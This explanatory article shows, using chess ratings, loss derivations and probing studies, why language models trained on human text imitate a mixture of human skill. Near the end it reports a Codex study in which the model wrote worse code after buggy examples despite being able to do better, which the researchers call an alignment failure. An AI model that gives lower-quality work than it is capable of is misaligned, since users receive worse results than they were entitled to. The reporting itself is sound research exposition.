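# Why large language models imitate the average human, and what that does to their chess and their reasoning

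## How language models are trained and why they are said to play like an average person

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and calculates a probability for everything that could come next. Developers make one by adjusting billions of internal numbers until those probabilities fit an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all started this way. Because this training fits the model to what people wrote, many observers conclude that it can only be about as good as people usually are, writing passable prose, making common reasoning mistakes and playing chess like a casual player. Much of the argument over that conclusion has used chess as a test case because the rules are exact, people have published billions of games, and the same numerical scale measures the playing strength of programs and people.

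### From next-token prediction to chat models

A model works on tokens, which are fragments of text. A token is often a word or part of one, but it can be as small as a character. The chess-playing models in *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), for example, were trained on an alphabet of 32 symbols. In next-token prediction, the training program gives the model the beginning of an existing text and compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that follows. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make that token more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

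A model that has had only this training is called a base model. It only continues text. If someone types a question, it may well produce four more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

Post-training is any later training that turns a base model into something else, usually a chat model, which responds to a message as an assistant would. One common method has people judge sample answers and then adjusts the model toward the answers they preferred. Slatton (2023) reported that OpenAI's chat models could not play chess while its "pure completion model" could. That model was GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which the researcher Nicholas Carlini connected to the chess site Lichess so that anyone could play it. It also had post-training, although it accepts raw text to continue and people often treat it as a base model. OpenAI describes it as an InstructGPT-class model,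 and InstructGPT is a standard GPT model with heavy tuning on human feedback, according to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024).

A reasoning model is a language model that has been trained further to write out a long chain of working before it answers. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) classified more than 50 models as reasoning or non-reasoning according to how their developers advertised them. A reasoning model's response has two visible parts, a section of "thinking" and then the final answer. Developers generally say they used reinforcement learning (training by reward), but vary in how much detail they disclose.

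Temperature is a setting that the user or developer picks after training. The model supplies probabilities, and a separate step draws a token from them. At temperature 1 the draw follows the probabilities exactly, so a token with probability 0.6 comes up six times in ten. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token. The usual calculation raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two candidates at 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 gives roughly 0.69 and 0.31, and 0.1 gives roughly 0.98 and 0.02. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.001, where the choice is almost deterministic, up to 1.5, which raises the probability of unlikely tokens.

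### How a chess game becomes text

Chess players have long written their games down, and the standard computer format for doing so is Portable Game Notation, or PGN. A game in PGN is mostly a list of moves:

`1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5`

Each square has a letter for its column and a number for its row. A capital letter stands for the piece that moves (N for knight, B for bishop), and a move without one is a pawn move. Here White pushes a pawn to e4, Black answers with a pawn to e5, both sides bring out a knight, and White's bishop goes to b5. A PGN file usually opens with header tags for the event, the players, their ratings and the result. A language model processes these as text, just like the moves that follow. The game Slatton posted was between GPT-3.5 and a chess program, but its header named two famous grandmasters, Anand and Topalov, as the players. It listed their ratings as 2779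 and 2740 and the result as a win for White.

A simple script can then get a model to play by sending it the moves so far, reading the next few tokens as its move, adding the opponent's reply and sending back the longer list. Zhang and colleagues did this with models they had trained only on PGN from a Lichess archive of about a billion human games. They never gave the models the rules or a picture of the board, and they didn't restrict the output, so a model could produce an illegal move or text that wasn't a move at all. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five consecutive attempts.

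The other common format, Forsyth–Edwards Notation or FEN, describes a single position. Kolasani and colleagues give this example:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/6P1/8/PPPPPP1P/RNBQKBNR b KQkq - 0 1`

The string describes the board row by row, starting from Black's side. Lowercase letters are black pieces, capitals are white ones, and digits count empty squares. Here `6P1` means six empty squares, a white pawn, and one more empty square, because White has opened by moving the g-pawn two squares. The `b` after the board means that it is Black's turn, and `KQkq` means that both players may still castle on either side. The remaining symbols cover a special pawn capture (en passant) and two move counters.

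A FEN string contains the whole board state, meaning which piece stands where, whose turn it is and which special rights remain. With a PGN list, a reader has to replay the moves to recover that state. The choice of format can matter a good deal. When Kolasani and colleagues replaced a board drawn in chess symbols with a FEN string, one small reasoning model, o4-mini on its low setting, went from 73 to 95 per cent of the points against an opponent that moved at random. These figures are rough because each setting had only 30 games, but the gap is large.

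A chess engine is a program built to find the strongest move. Stockfish, the best-known one, searches through possible moves and replies, and picks the move that leads to the best position it can force against good defence. A small neural network estimates how good the position at the end of each line is. Researchers who study language models use engines as opponents and to judge single moves. To judge a move, an engine measures advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a formula from Lichess converts that number into a percentage chance of winning. Kolasani and colleagues follow the Lichess cut-offs. A move is a "blunder" if it lowers the player's chance of winning by 30 percentage points or more, a "mistake" if it lowers it by 20 to 30, and an "inaccuracy" if it lowers it by 10 to 20. These labels are more lenient than ordinary speech. In a level position, giving away a knight,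 worth about three pawns, lowers the chance of winning from 50 per cent to about 25, so it counts only as a mistake, while giving away the queen counts as a blunder.

### Ratings

A rating is a number for playing strength that comes entirely from results. The oldest system still in wide use is Elo's, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. It predicts a player's expected score E, which is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw, from the player's rating R and the opponent's:

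E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R)/400))

If a player rated 1700 meets one rated 1500, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 76 points and the weaker one 24. The International Chess Federation's rating table (FIDE, 2023) has the same figures for a 200-point gap. After each game or event, players who did better than expected gain rating points, and those who did worse lose them.

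Most language models have no history of rated games against people, so researchers estimate their ratings by having them play chess engines at settings that have already been rated. They then find the rating at which the model's total expected score equals its actual score. Zhang and colleagues first had Stockfish's weaker levels play several hundred games on Lichess, which gave level 1 a rating of about 1550. A model that scored 24 per cent of the points against level 1 would be rated around 1350. Any error in the engine's rating carries over to the model's.

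Some landmarks help in reading such numbers:

| Player | Rating | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Program that picks legal moves at random | about −122 | engine levels matched to Chess.com |
| Average Chess.com user | 611 | Chess.com, November 2025 |
| Median Lichess player | close to 1500 | Lichess |
| Average club player, as originally intended | 1500 | US Chess Federation |
| Master | 2200 | US Chess Federation |
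| Most grandmasters | 2500 and above | FIDE |
| Magnus Carlsen | 2839 | Chess.com |

The third column is needed because a rating can be interpreted only if one knows who else is in the pool. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding a thousand points to everybody's rating would change no prediction. The rating systems also differ. According to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*, FIDE uses Elo, while Chess.com and Lichess use two versions of a later method called Glicko. Even if they all used the same system, their ratings would not be comparable, because the players would still differ. Chess.com's glossary, *Chess Terms*, gives the example of the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, whose blitz rating on the site differs from his FIDE blitz rating.

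Ratings from different chess sites can't be compared directly. For the two ordinary online players in the table, rated 1500 and 611, the formula predicts that the median Lichess player would take more than 99 per cent of the points from the average Chess.com user, which is not credible. A language model reported to "play at 1500" could therefore be typical of one site's members or far better than another's. FIDE publishes no ratings below 1400, so its list doesn't help with weak players either.

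### The claim

Most people who believe that language models play chess like ordinary humans got the idea from watching a model play. In February 2023, a game in which ChatGPT played Black against Stockfish spread online. Kotaku Australia (2023) described ChatGPT's illegal moves as a "cheating spree" and noted that it still lost. The Reddit user who staged the game attributed the illegal moves to ChatGPT's inability to keep track of the board. ChatGPT tended to do better in openings. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that with the right prompt ChatGPT's moves stayed legal until about move 20 or 30, after which its play tended to break down.

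Later models showed the same pattern more clearly. In *LLM chess*, the grandmaster McShane (2025) annotated a game that OpenAI's o3 won against xAI's Grok 4 in the final of an exhibition tournament in August 2025. The first ten moves on each side follow a well-known line of the Sicilian Defence. On move 11 o3, playing White, advanced a pawn and exposed its queen to Grok 4's bishop. It then left the queen where it was, and Grok 4 took it. Four moves later Grok 4 used its own queen to capture a pawn on a square where a knight could attack its king and queen together, and lost the queen. McShane guesses that the openings make sense because the models are repeating them. Both players were reasoning models, though, so the game provides little direct evidence about base models.

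Experts trace language models' weakness at chess to their training. After ChatGPT lost to a 1979 Atari chess program, the IBM engineer Chris Hay argued in IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess* that chess is a search problem, while language models rely on learned correlations between words. Steven Abreu of the University of Groningen told Innovation Origins that such a model only gives less frequent moves a lower probability and does not learn to rule moves out.

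Put together as an argument, the claim has four premises:

1. Training rewards matching what people wrote.
2. Most of what people wrote on a given task is of ordinary quality.
3. So the model's output is of ordinary quality.
4. Nothing in the training rewards winning or being right, so nothing lifts the output above that level.

Chess illustrates the second premise. The Lichess archive, for example, contains games by everyone who plays there, and only a small minority of those players are masters.

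Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, puts the first and fourth premises most bluntly. In *Richard Sutton*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he describes a language model's training examples as "here's a situation, and here's what a person did", implying that the model should do the same. He argues that such a system has no goal, and that without one "there's no right thing to say". Patel objects that predicting the next token is a goal. Sutton replies that predicting tokens doesn't affect which tokens arrive, so it isn't a goal in his sense. The fourth premise needs this stricter sense because a base model's training does have a target, which is the move somebody played, whether or not it won.

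Taken literally, the fourth premise covers only next-token prediction. Training on feedback from human raters rewards answers that people like, but it still doesn't reward winning at chess. The premise no longer applies when a developer rewards a model for correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues start from a milder form of the claim, the assumption that a model that imitates experts can at best match an expert. The limit would then be the strongest player in the data, who is far better than the ordinary one. Someone who rejects the third premise, because a model could imitate only the good players in its data, may still hold that the model cannot beat those players.

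## What it means to match human text, and four senses of "average"

The argument's first premise is that training rewards a model for matching what people wrote. This follows from the formula developers use to score the model's predictions, which also shows which "average human" the model comes to resemble.

### The loss and where it is lowest

For each token in the training text, the training program records −log q, where q is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of 1 scores 0, 0.5 scores 0.69, and 0.01 scores 4.6. The average of these scores is the cross-entropy loss, which training reduces.

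Suppose the same context comes up many times and people continue it in different ways. Let p(y) be the share of occasions on which people chose continuation y, and q(y) the model's probability for it. The score −log q(y) then turns up on a fraction p(y) of the occasions, so the average loss in this context is

L = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) splits this into two parts:

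L = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The first part is the entropy of the data. It measures how much people differ in what they do here, and since it doesn't contain q, no amount of training changes it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. It can't be negative, because log t is at most t − 1 for any positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Taking t = q(y)/p(y) and summing over the continuations that people used gives

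−KL = Σ p(y) log [q(y)/p(y)] ≤ Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) ≤ 0

The divergence is zero only if q(y) = p(y) for every y, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares in the data. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses the same split, averaged over all contexts, and calls the two parts the irreducible and the reducible loss.

When many players contribute to the data, p is a mixture, which Zhang and colleagues define as the average of the players' individual move distributions in the same position. They show that an ideal learner, with unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent, learns exactly this average. A move's probability in the average depends only on how often people played it, not on its quality.

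### A worked example

Take two invented chess positions. In the ordinary position the sound move is fairly easy to find. In the trap position an attractive move loses. Weak players supply 70 per cent of the games and strong players 30 per cent, and "other" stands for all the remaining moves, treated as one. (A written move is usually several tokens long, but their probabilities multiply and their losses add up, so a whole move can count as a single item.)

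| Position | Players | Sound move | Blunder | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Weak | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Ordinary | Strong | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Ordinary | **Mixture** | **53.5%** | **26%** | **20.5%** |
| Trap | Weak | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Trap | Strong | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Trap | **Mixture** | **32%** | **54.5%** | **13.5%** |

Each mixture figure is a weighted average. For the sound move in the ordinary position, it is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 85 = 53.5.

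Here is the loss in the ordinary position for five models that differ only in the probabilities they give:

| Model's probabilities (sound / blunder / other) | Loss in nats | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture: 53.5 / 26 / 20.5 | 1.010 | 0 |
| The weak players': 40 / 35 / 25 | 1.047 | 0.038 |
| Equal thirds | 1.099 | 0.089 |
| The strong players': 85 / 5 / 10 | 1.338 | 0.328 |
| Almost certain of the sound move: 98 / 1 / 1 | 2.152 | 1.142 |

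A model that plays exactly like the strong players would win far more games than one that guesses evenly among the three options, but it has a higher loss. This is because players blundered here in 26 per cent of the games, and the strong-playing model gave that blunder a probability of only 5 per cent. Further training on these games would make it play worse.

Training pulls a model toward whoever is in the data, even if that is a single person. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes chess language models that each start as a copy of one general model and then train on the games of a single grandmaster. The loss is still cross-entropy, but it covers only the grandmaster's moves, not the opponents'. It is therefore lowest when the model matches that grandmaster's move distribution.

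### Four meanings of "average human"

When people say that a model plays like the average human, they can mean at least four things.

People who say "average" may mean a random draw from the population, which here means picking a game at random from all those that reached the position and looking at the move the player made. In the ordinary position, this gives the sound move 53.5 per cent of the time.

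They may mean the arithmetic mean of people's answers, which requires the answers to be numbers. If six people guess that a film lasts 90 minutes and four guess 140, the mean is 110, which nobody guessed. A model that matched those ten answers would output 90 six times in ten and 140 four times in ten. It would be averaging the probabilities of the answers rather than the answers themselves. The mean of many guesses is often closer to the truth than a typical guess, but a model that imitates the guessers doesn't get that benefit. Chess moves have no mean, since nothing lies halfway between a bishop move and a pawn move.

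"Average" could also mean the most common choice. That choice is the sound move in the ordinary position but the blunder in the trap position, so a player who always chose the most common move would fall into the trap every time.

Finally, "average" can mean a person of median skill, the one in the middle when all the players are ranked by strength. In the example, weak players supply 70 per cent of the games, so the median player is weak if each player is weighted by number of games.

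| Sense of "average" | Ordinary position | Trap position |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | sound 53.5%, blunder 26% | sound 32%, blunder 54.5% |
| Mean of answers | doesn't exist for moves | doesn't exist for moves |
| Most common choice | always the sound move | always the blunder |
| Median player | sound 40%, blunder 35% | sound 20%, blunder 65% |

A perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 gives the random draw. Sampling follows the model's probabilities, those probabilities equal the mixture, and the mixture is what a random draw from the players produces. (At a temperature near 0 the same model gives the most common choice instead.)

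If each move has a value, the expected value of a move drawn from the mixture is the weighted average of the players' expected values, so it can't exceed the best player's. In the ordinary position, the model plays the sound move 53.5 per cent of the time, between the weak players' 40 per cent and the strong players' 85. Zhang and colleagues prove the general result for temperature 1, assuming that every player is equally likely to be the one moving in any given position.

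In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this with facts instead of moves. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of them and got the rest wrong in different ways. They then trained GPT-2, a small older language model, on paragraphs written by these simulated experts. When they sampled from the model at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the share that each expert knew. Abreu and colleagues also explain how a model can exceed this limit. If lawyers write most of the text about law and cryptographers most of the text about cryptography, the weights in the mixture change with the subject, and the model can be better across all subjects than any one of its writers.

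So a model at temperature 1 has average quality in a precise sense, but its mistakes don't look like an average player's. The median player in the example is weak in every position, while a model given only the current position in effect samples a new player for each move, with a 70% chance of a weak player and a 30% chance of a strong one.

The difference shows up over a whole game. Over twenty ordinary positions, with independent choices in each, the weak player makes 7 blunders on average, the strong player 1, and the model 5.2, which is exactly the population average. But the chance of getting through all twenty without a blunder is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, for the strong player and 0.65^20, or about 1 in 5,500, for the weak player. For a player drawn at random and kept for the whole game, it is about 11 per cent, nearly all of it from the strong players. For the model, which changes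 player at each move, it is 0.74^20, or about 1 in 400.

The effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers, although real games aren't twenty copies of one position. A single blunder can lose a game, so a player who is strong on some moves and weak on others will have results much closer to the weak player's. This model is better than the median player and still produces far fewer games without a blunder than the population does. If its input includes the earlier moves, it can estimate the player's strength and adjust the 70/30 weights. The more fully it adjusts them, the weaker the effect becomes.

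### Who is in the data

The argument's second premise, that most of what people wrote on a given task is of ordinary quality, is a claim about p, which counts pieces of text rather than people. Someone with 5,000 recorded games therefore has 5,000 times the weight of someone with one, and someone whose games were never recorded has no weight.

The largest public chess archive shows how specific such a population can be. By June 2026 the Lichess database held 7,949,495,674 rated standard games, more than 86 million of them from that month. All of them were played on one website by people who chose to play for rating points. Many of the games are very fast. In the sample game on the download page, the clock times are around thirty seconds and one side lost on time. A model trained on these files is often learning from someone who moved in a second or two and might well have avoided a blunder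 with ten minutes to think.

The files also include games played by programs, whose accounts the archive marks with a "BOT" title so that users can remove them. About 6 per cent of the games carry Stockfish's evaluation after each move as a comment in the text. If a developer leaves those comments in, the model learns to predict the engine's evaluations as well as people's moves.

Developers can change which population a model imitates by choosing different games. The Lichess user nikonoel publishes a filtered version of the archive that keeps only games between a player rated at least 2400 and an opponent rated at least 2200, and excludes bullet, the fastest category. A model that matched these games perfectly would imitate people far above the site's median of about 1500. OpenAI has also filtered chess games by rating before training on them.

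Suppose a filter reverses the shares in the running example, so that strong players supply 70 per cent of the games. In the ordinary position, the mixture becomes 71.5 per cent sound moves and 14 per cent blunders. In the trap position, it becomes 48 per cent sound moves and 40.5 per cent blunders, so the sound move is now the most common choice. The formula for the loss does not change.

General text is harder to describe because web pages rarely come with information about who wrote them. *AboutMe* (2024) therefore uses pages on which people describe themselves, taken from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers often train on. It runs the websites through ten filters modelled on those in earlier work on language models. Some filters select for "quality" and others for English. The quality filters that are themselves models favoured certain subjects, and so removed writing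 by people in different occupations at different rates.

*QuRating* (2024), a paper on selecting training text by quality, found similar patterns. Selecting for educational value cut pages associated with bands, DJs and drummers. Selecting for writing style cut those of YouTubers and hackers and slightly favoured European websites, while selecting for required expertise cut those of quilters and beauty therapists. Web text was already skewed before any selection, since people without easy internet access write little of it.

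Editing probably shifts the mixture further. A published solution to a problem usually leaves out the author's failed attempts, and people with no idea how to solve it are unlikely to publish anything. On such problems the imitated population should be better than the general public. There's less reason to expect that where many people publish with little checking, as they do with casual opinions or fast online chess. The second premise is plausible if "ordinary" means ordinary for the people who supply the data, but it doesn't follow that a member of the public would do equally well.

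### What changes when the match is only approximate

No real model equals the mixture. The derivation gives the best possible q, but a real model has a limited number of parameters and trains on a limited amount of text. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) divides the remaining error into a part due to the finite model and a part due to finite data.

In 2020 nobody could say how large the error was for language. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) measured how the loss fell as models grew and estimated the level at which it would stop falling. The paper treated that level as the entropy of the data, which assumes that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the data exactly. For tiny images of 8 by 8 pixels, models with a billion internal numbers, or parameters, were close to that level.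 For language, the loss curve had not flattened enough to give a meaningful estimate.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues now put the lowest achievable loss on recent web text at about 0.317 nats per byte (roughly, per character), with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The largest models they trace in a series called Delphi, with 9.7 billion parameters, have a loss of 0.446. A token in these texts is almost five bytes long, so the difference of 0.13 nats per byte comes to about 0.63 nats per token. Since e to the power −0.63 is 0.53, the model gives the actual next token, on a geometric average, about 53 per cent of the probability that a perfect predictor would give it. Across the range of estimates, the figure runs from about 40 to 57 per cent. These models are small by current standards, and loss falls steadily with size, but the gap is large enough to matter.

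*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that more parameters and more data reduce the reducible error but leave the entropy unchanged. Scaling up a model trained only on next-token prediction therefore only brings it closer to the mixture. If the mixture blunders in 54.5 per cent of trap positions, the model's blunder rate will approach that figure.

A model can also fall short by predicting tokens at the right overall frequencies but in the wrong contexts. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues checked calibration, meaning whether a token that a model rates at 70 per cent comes next about 70 per cent of the time. For two families of base models, Pythia and Qwen, the average gap between the model's confidence in its top choice and how often that choice was right was only about 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. They note, however, that a predictor that ignores the context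 and always gives each token its overall frequency in the language would also be perfectly calibrated.

Suppose the two chess positions occur equally often and a model can't tell them apart. Its loss is lowest if it predicts the average of the two mixtures in both, which is 42.75 per cent sound moves, 40.25 per cent blunders and 17 per cent other moves. Its total number of blunders then matches the population's, but it blunders in 40 per cent of ordinary positions, compared with 26 per cent for people, and falls for the trap less often than people do. A limited model therefore averages over situations that players can easily distinguish, as well as over the players themselves.

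Such failures should be most common in rare situations. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) models the data as a long list of patterns, a few very common and most rare, and treats scaling as a frontier that moves further down the list as models grow. Chess games soon reach rare positions. In the archive that Zhang and colleagues used, most positions after move 16 and before the endgame occur only once, so the data contain only one player's move for each. A model that memorised the data would put all its probability on that move. To approximate the mixture of moves that different players would choose, it has to generalise from similar positions, and it may do so badly.

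Some direct evidence suggests that models fail to match their data more often in chess than in ordinary text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared models that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights and the order of their training text. Two such models would agree if both matched the data, so any disagreement means that at least one is in error. General-purpose models disagreed more on chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and formal proofs than on ordinary web text. Disagreement shows only part of the error, because models trained in the same way mostly make the same errors. For the 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi models on web text, it accounted for at most about 14 per cent of the gap to a perfect predictor.

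The loss also does little to prevent moves that nobody would play. If a model gives 2 per cent of its probability to such moves and divides the rest in the same proportions as the mixture, its loss rises by −log 0.98, or about 0.02 nats. That is around half the excess loss in the table for playing like the weak players, and small compared with the gaps measured for real models. But over forty moves at temperature 1, the model has about a 55 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^40) of playing at least one such move.

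## Predicting a particular writer instead of the average one

The text so far usually contains clues to who is writing, so a model rarely has to predict what people in general would write next. If a chess game opens with several precise moves, for example, the player is probably good. Training rewards a model for using such clues, because the loss is lowest when its probabilities match what people wrote after that particular text. Researchers use the term conditioning for the way text already in the context changes the model's predictions.

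### How evidence of skill changes the mixture

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. With two groups of players, it reads

P(strong | context) / P(weak | context) = [P(strong) / P(weak)] × [P(context | strong) / P(context | weak)]

The first ratio on the right is the odds that the player is strong before considering the moves. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely a strong player is to make those moves than a weak one. In the running example, strong players supply 30 per cent of the games, so the odds start at 30 to 70. If a strong player is 21 times more likely than a weak one to make the earlier moves, the odds become 630 to 70, or 9 to 1, and the strong players' share of the mixture rises from 30 to 90 per cent.

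Each group plays as before, and only the weights change. In the trap position, the probability of the sound move rises from 32 per cent to 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 per cent.

| Evidence so far | Strong players' share | Sound move in the trap position | Blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blunder in an ordinary position | 6% | 22% | 63% |
| None | 30% | 32% | 54.5% |
| Moves 21 times likelier from a strong player | 90% | 56% | 33.5% |
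| Certainty that the player is strong | 100% | 60% | 30% |

A ratio of 21 takes only a few moves to build up. In the ordinary position, a strong player is 85/40, or 2.125, times as likely as a weak one to play a sound move, so four sound moves give a ratio of about 20 if the choices are independent. A weak player is seven times as likely as a strong one to blunder there, so a single blunder cuts the strong player's share from 90 per cent to 56.

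When a model plays a game, its own earlier moves become part of the evidence it uses to predict the next one. If it predicts perfectly from the full list of moves, the product of its move probabilities equals the probability of the whole game among human games. Sampling from the model is then like picking one player at random and keeping that player to the end. The model therefore produces the same share of blunder-free games as the population does, far more than a model that sees only the current position. It tends to keep playing as well or as badly as it started, so an early blunder makes later ones more likely.

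### A chess model's estimate of its players' skill

A real model might not do anything like this. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for such an estimate inside two small models he had trained, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million. They learned to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games. The text contained only the moves, with no ratings, rules or pictures of the board. The larger model made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and scored 64 per cent against Stockfish's lowest level, which Karvonen rates at about 1300. All 100 games in a random sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't replaying games from memory.

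As such a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations (512 of them here). Karvonen read these with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that only take weighted sums of the activations. A probe can't do much calculation of its own, so if it can identify where the pieces are, the model must already have computed their positions.

Karvonen trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to identify it as empty or occupied by one of 12 kinds of piece, six for each side. On 10,000 games that neither the model nor the probes had seen, the probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. Probes on the same network with random weights were correct on 74.7 per cent, because many squares are easy to guess.

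He then checked whether the model uses this information. He chose a piece the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, without changing the game text. If the model relies on its internal board, its next moves should be legal on a board without the piece. After the edit, 92 per cent of its moves were legal on that board, compared with 40.5 per cent without the edit.

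The same method worked for skill. Karvonen first trained a probe to estimate White's rating between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, but a probe on an untrained network had an error of only 215. Most players in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle was usually close. He therefore gave the probe a clearer task, to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050. It succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, against 69.3 per cent for a probe on the untrained network. The model was never given ratings, yet its activations contained a good deal of information about the players' strength.

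To test whether this information affects play, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak ones, and took the difference. He then added or subtracted a multiple of this "skill vector" from the activations throughout a game. Each score below comes from 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest level.

| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
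|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drop in the last column is weaker evidence than it seems, because changing a network's activations can easily make it play worse, though Karvonen made sure that more than 98 per cent of the moves stayed legal. An improvement is less likely to happen by accident. From the normal start the improvement is small, and Karvonen suggests that there was little room for one, since the average rating in the training games was 1690, already above the models' own level.

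Starting games with twenty random moves cut the larger model's score from 69.6 to 16.7 per cent, and the skill vector recovered about half of the loss. So the model could have played much better from these positions than it did. Karvonen's explanation is that the random moves looked like weak play, so the model predicted more weak play. His probe supports this, classing 99.4 per cent of 4,000 such games as low-skill. That figure needs some caution, because the probe had only two labels and random moves don't look much like the play of either group. The rest of the loss may have come from positions that were already bad or were unfamiliar to the model.

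### Setting the skill level with a label

Karvonen's models had to infer the players' strength from the moves. A developer can also write it into the training data. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* by putting both players' ratings at the start of each game record. Their model, Allie, has 355 million parameters and learned from 91 million fast games played on Lichess in 2022. They thinned out the crowded rating bands so that each 100-point band supplied roughly the same number of games.

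A separate token for each rating would have left few games per token, and nothing would have marked 1700 and 1705 as nearly the same. Allie instead has one learned vector for a weak player, rated 500, and one for a strong player, rated 3000. A player rated k gets a blend of the two:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k)/2500

The blend is half weak and half strong for a player rated 1750, and one fifth weak and four fifths strong for a player rated 2500.

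Allie's top prediction matched the human player's move 55.7 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's matched 53.7 per cent of the time on the same positions. Maia, an earlier set of nine networks each trained on games by players in one rating range, matched 51.6 per cent of the time when the researchers always used the network closest to the players' level.

To test whether the models played at the right strength, the researchers put several versions of Allie and Maia online, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games against them. The plainest version of Allie set its label to the opponent's rating and sampled its moves at temperature 1. If the label worked perfectly, Allie would score about 50 per cent against everyone. The researchers grouped the opponents by rating and compared each group's average rating with the rating implied by Allie's results against that group. The average gap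 was 127 points and the largest was 351. Allie was roughly a match for players below 2100, but against players rated around 2500 it performed like a player rated 2136. When it kept the label at 2500 and always played the most likely move, it performed at 2260 against them.

The best-known result, an average gap of 49 points against players rated from 1000 to 2600, comes from a version that also searches ahead, spending longer on positions where Allie predicts that a person would think longer. Against opponents rated around 2500, this version performed at 2528. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues call that grandmaster strength, but these were fast games with Lichess ratings, and the 2500 usually associated with grandmasters is a FIDE rating.

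The plain version of Allie struggles against strong opponents even though its training games included players at that level. A strong player's move often depends on calculating several moves ahead, and without search Allie has to produce that move in a single pass through the network. A label can therefore identify the right group of players without enabling the model to play like them.

### Buggy code in, buggier code out

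Context can also make a model's output worse. OpenAI's Codex was a GPT model trained further on public code from GitHub, much of which contains bugs. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested versions of it on 158 short programming problems that came with automatic tests. For 30 of these problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, the sort that often gives a wrong answer without an error message. They then put three other solved problems in front of each test problem as examples, with solutions that were either all correct or all subtly buggy.

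Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped a little but didn't close the gap. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. This fits the Bayes calculation, since correct examples are evidence of a careful programmer. They may also help in other ways, such as by showing what a complete answer looks like.

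The gap grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code after buggy examples than smaller ones did, but they fell further short of their own performance after clean examples. The paper's explanation is that buggy code on the internet tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model predicts the text better by continuing with bugs. A larger model is better at programming and may also be better at recognizing what sort of programmer wrote the code.

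Chen and colleagues doubt that the bugs merely confused the model, because GitHub has plenty of poor code and they had chosen bugs that are common there. They conclude that Codex was able to write better code but didn't, and they count this as a failure of alignment rather than of ability. They suggest, among other remedies, labeling the training code by quality and then asking for the "high quality" label when using the model, much as Allie's users could ask for a 2500 player.

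Later studies of code point the same way but test the idea less directly. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave models half-finished programs to complete. On one set of problems, the models solved 41.1 to 54.9 per cent at the first attempt when the beginning was clean, and 0.5 to 3.1 per cent when it contained a potential bug. Most of that drop may have little to do with imitating a careless programmer, because the models had to finish a program that was already going wrong and often seemed not to react to the bug.

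*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested models on bug-prone code and found that they were about as likely to write a buggy completion as a correct one. This is closer to the trap position than to Chen and colleagues' experiment, because the difficulty comes from the task rather than the quality of the earlier text. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that correct, relevant examples in the prompt can substantially reduce bugs.

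Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Codex experiment on 2026 models. The effect may well be smaller in them, since developers now reward models for code that passes tests, but that is a guess.

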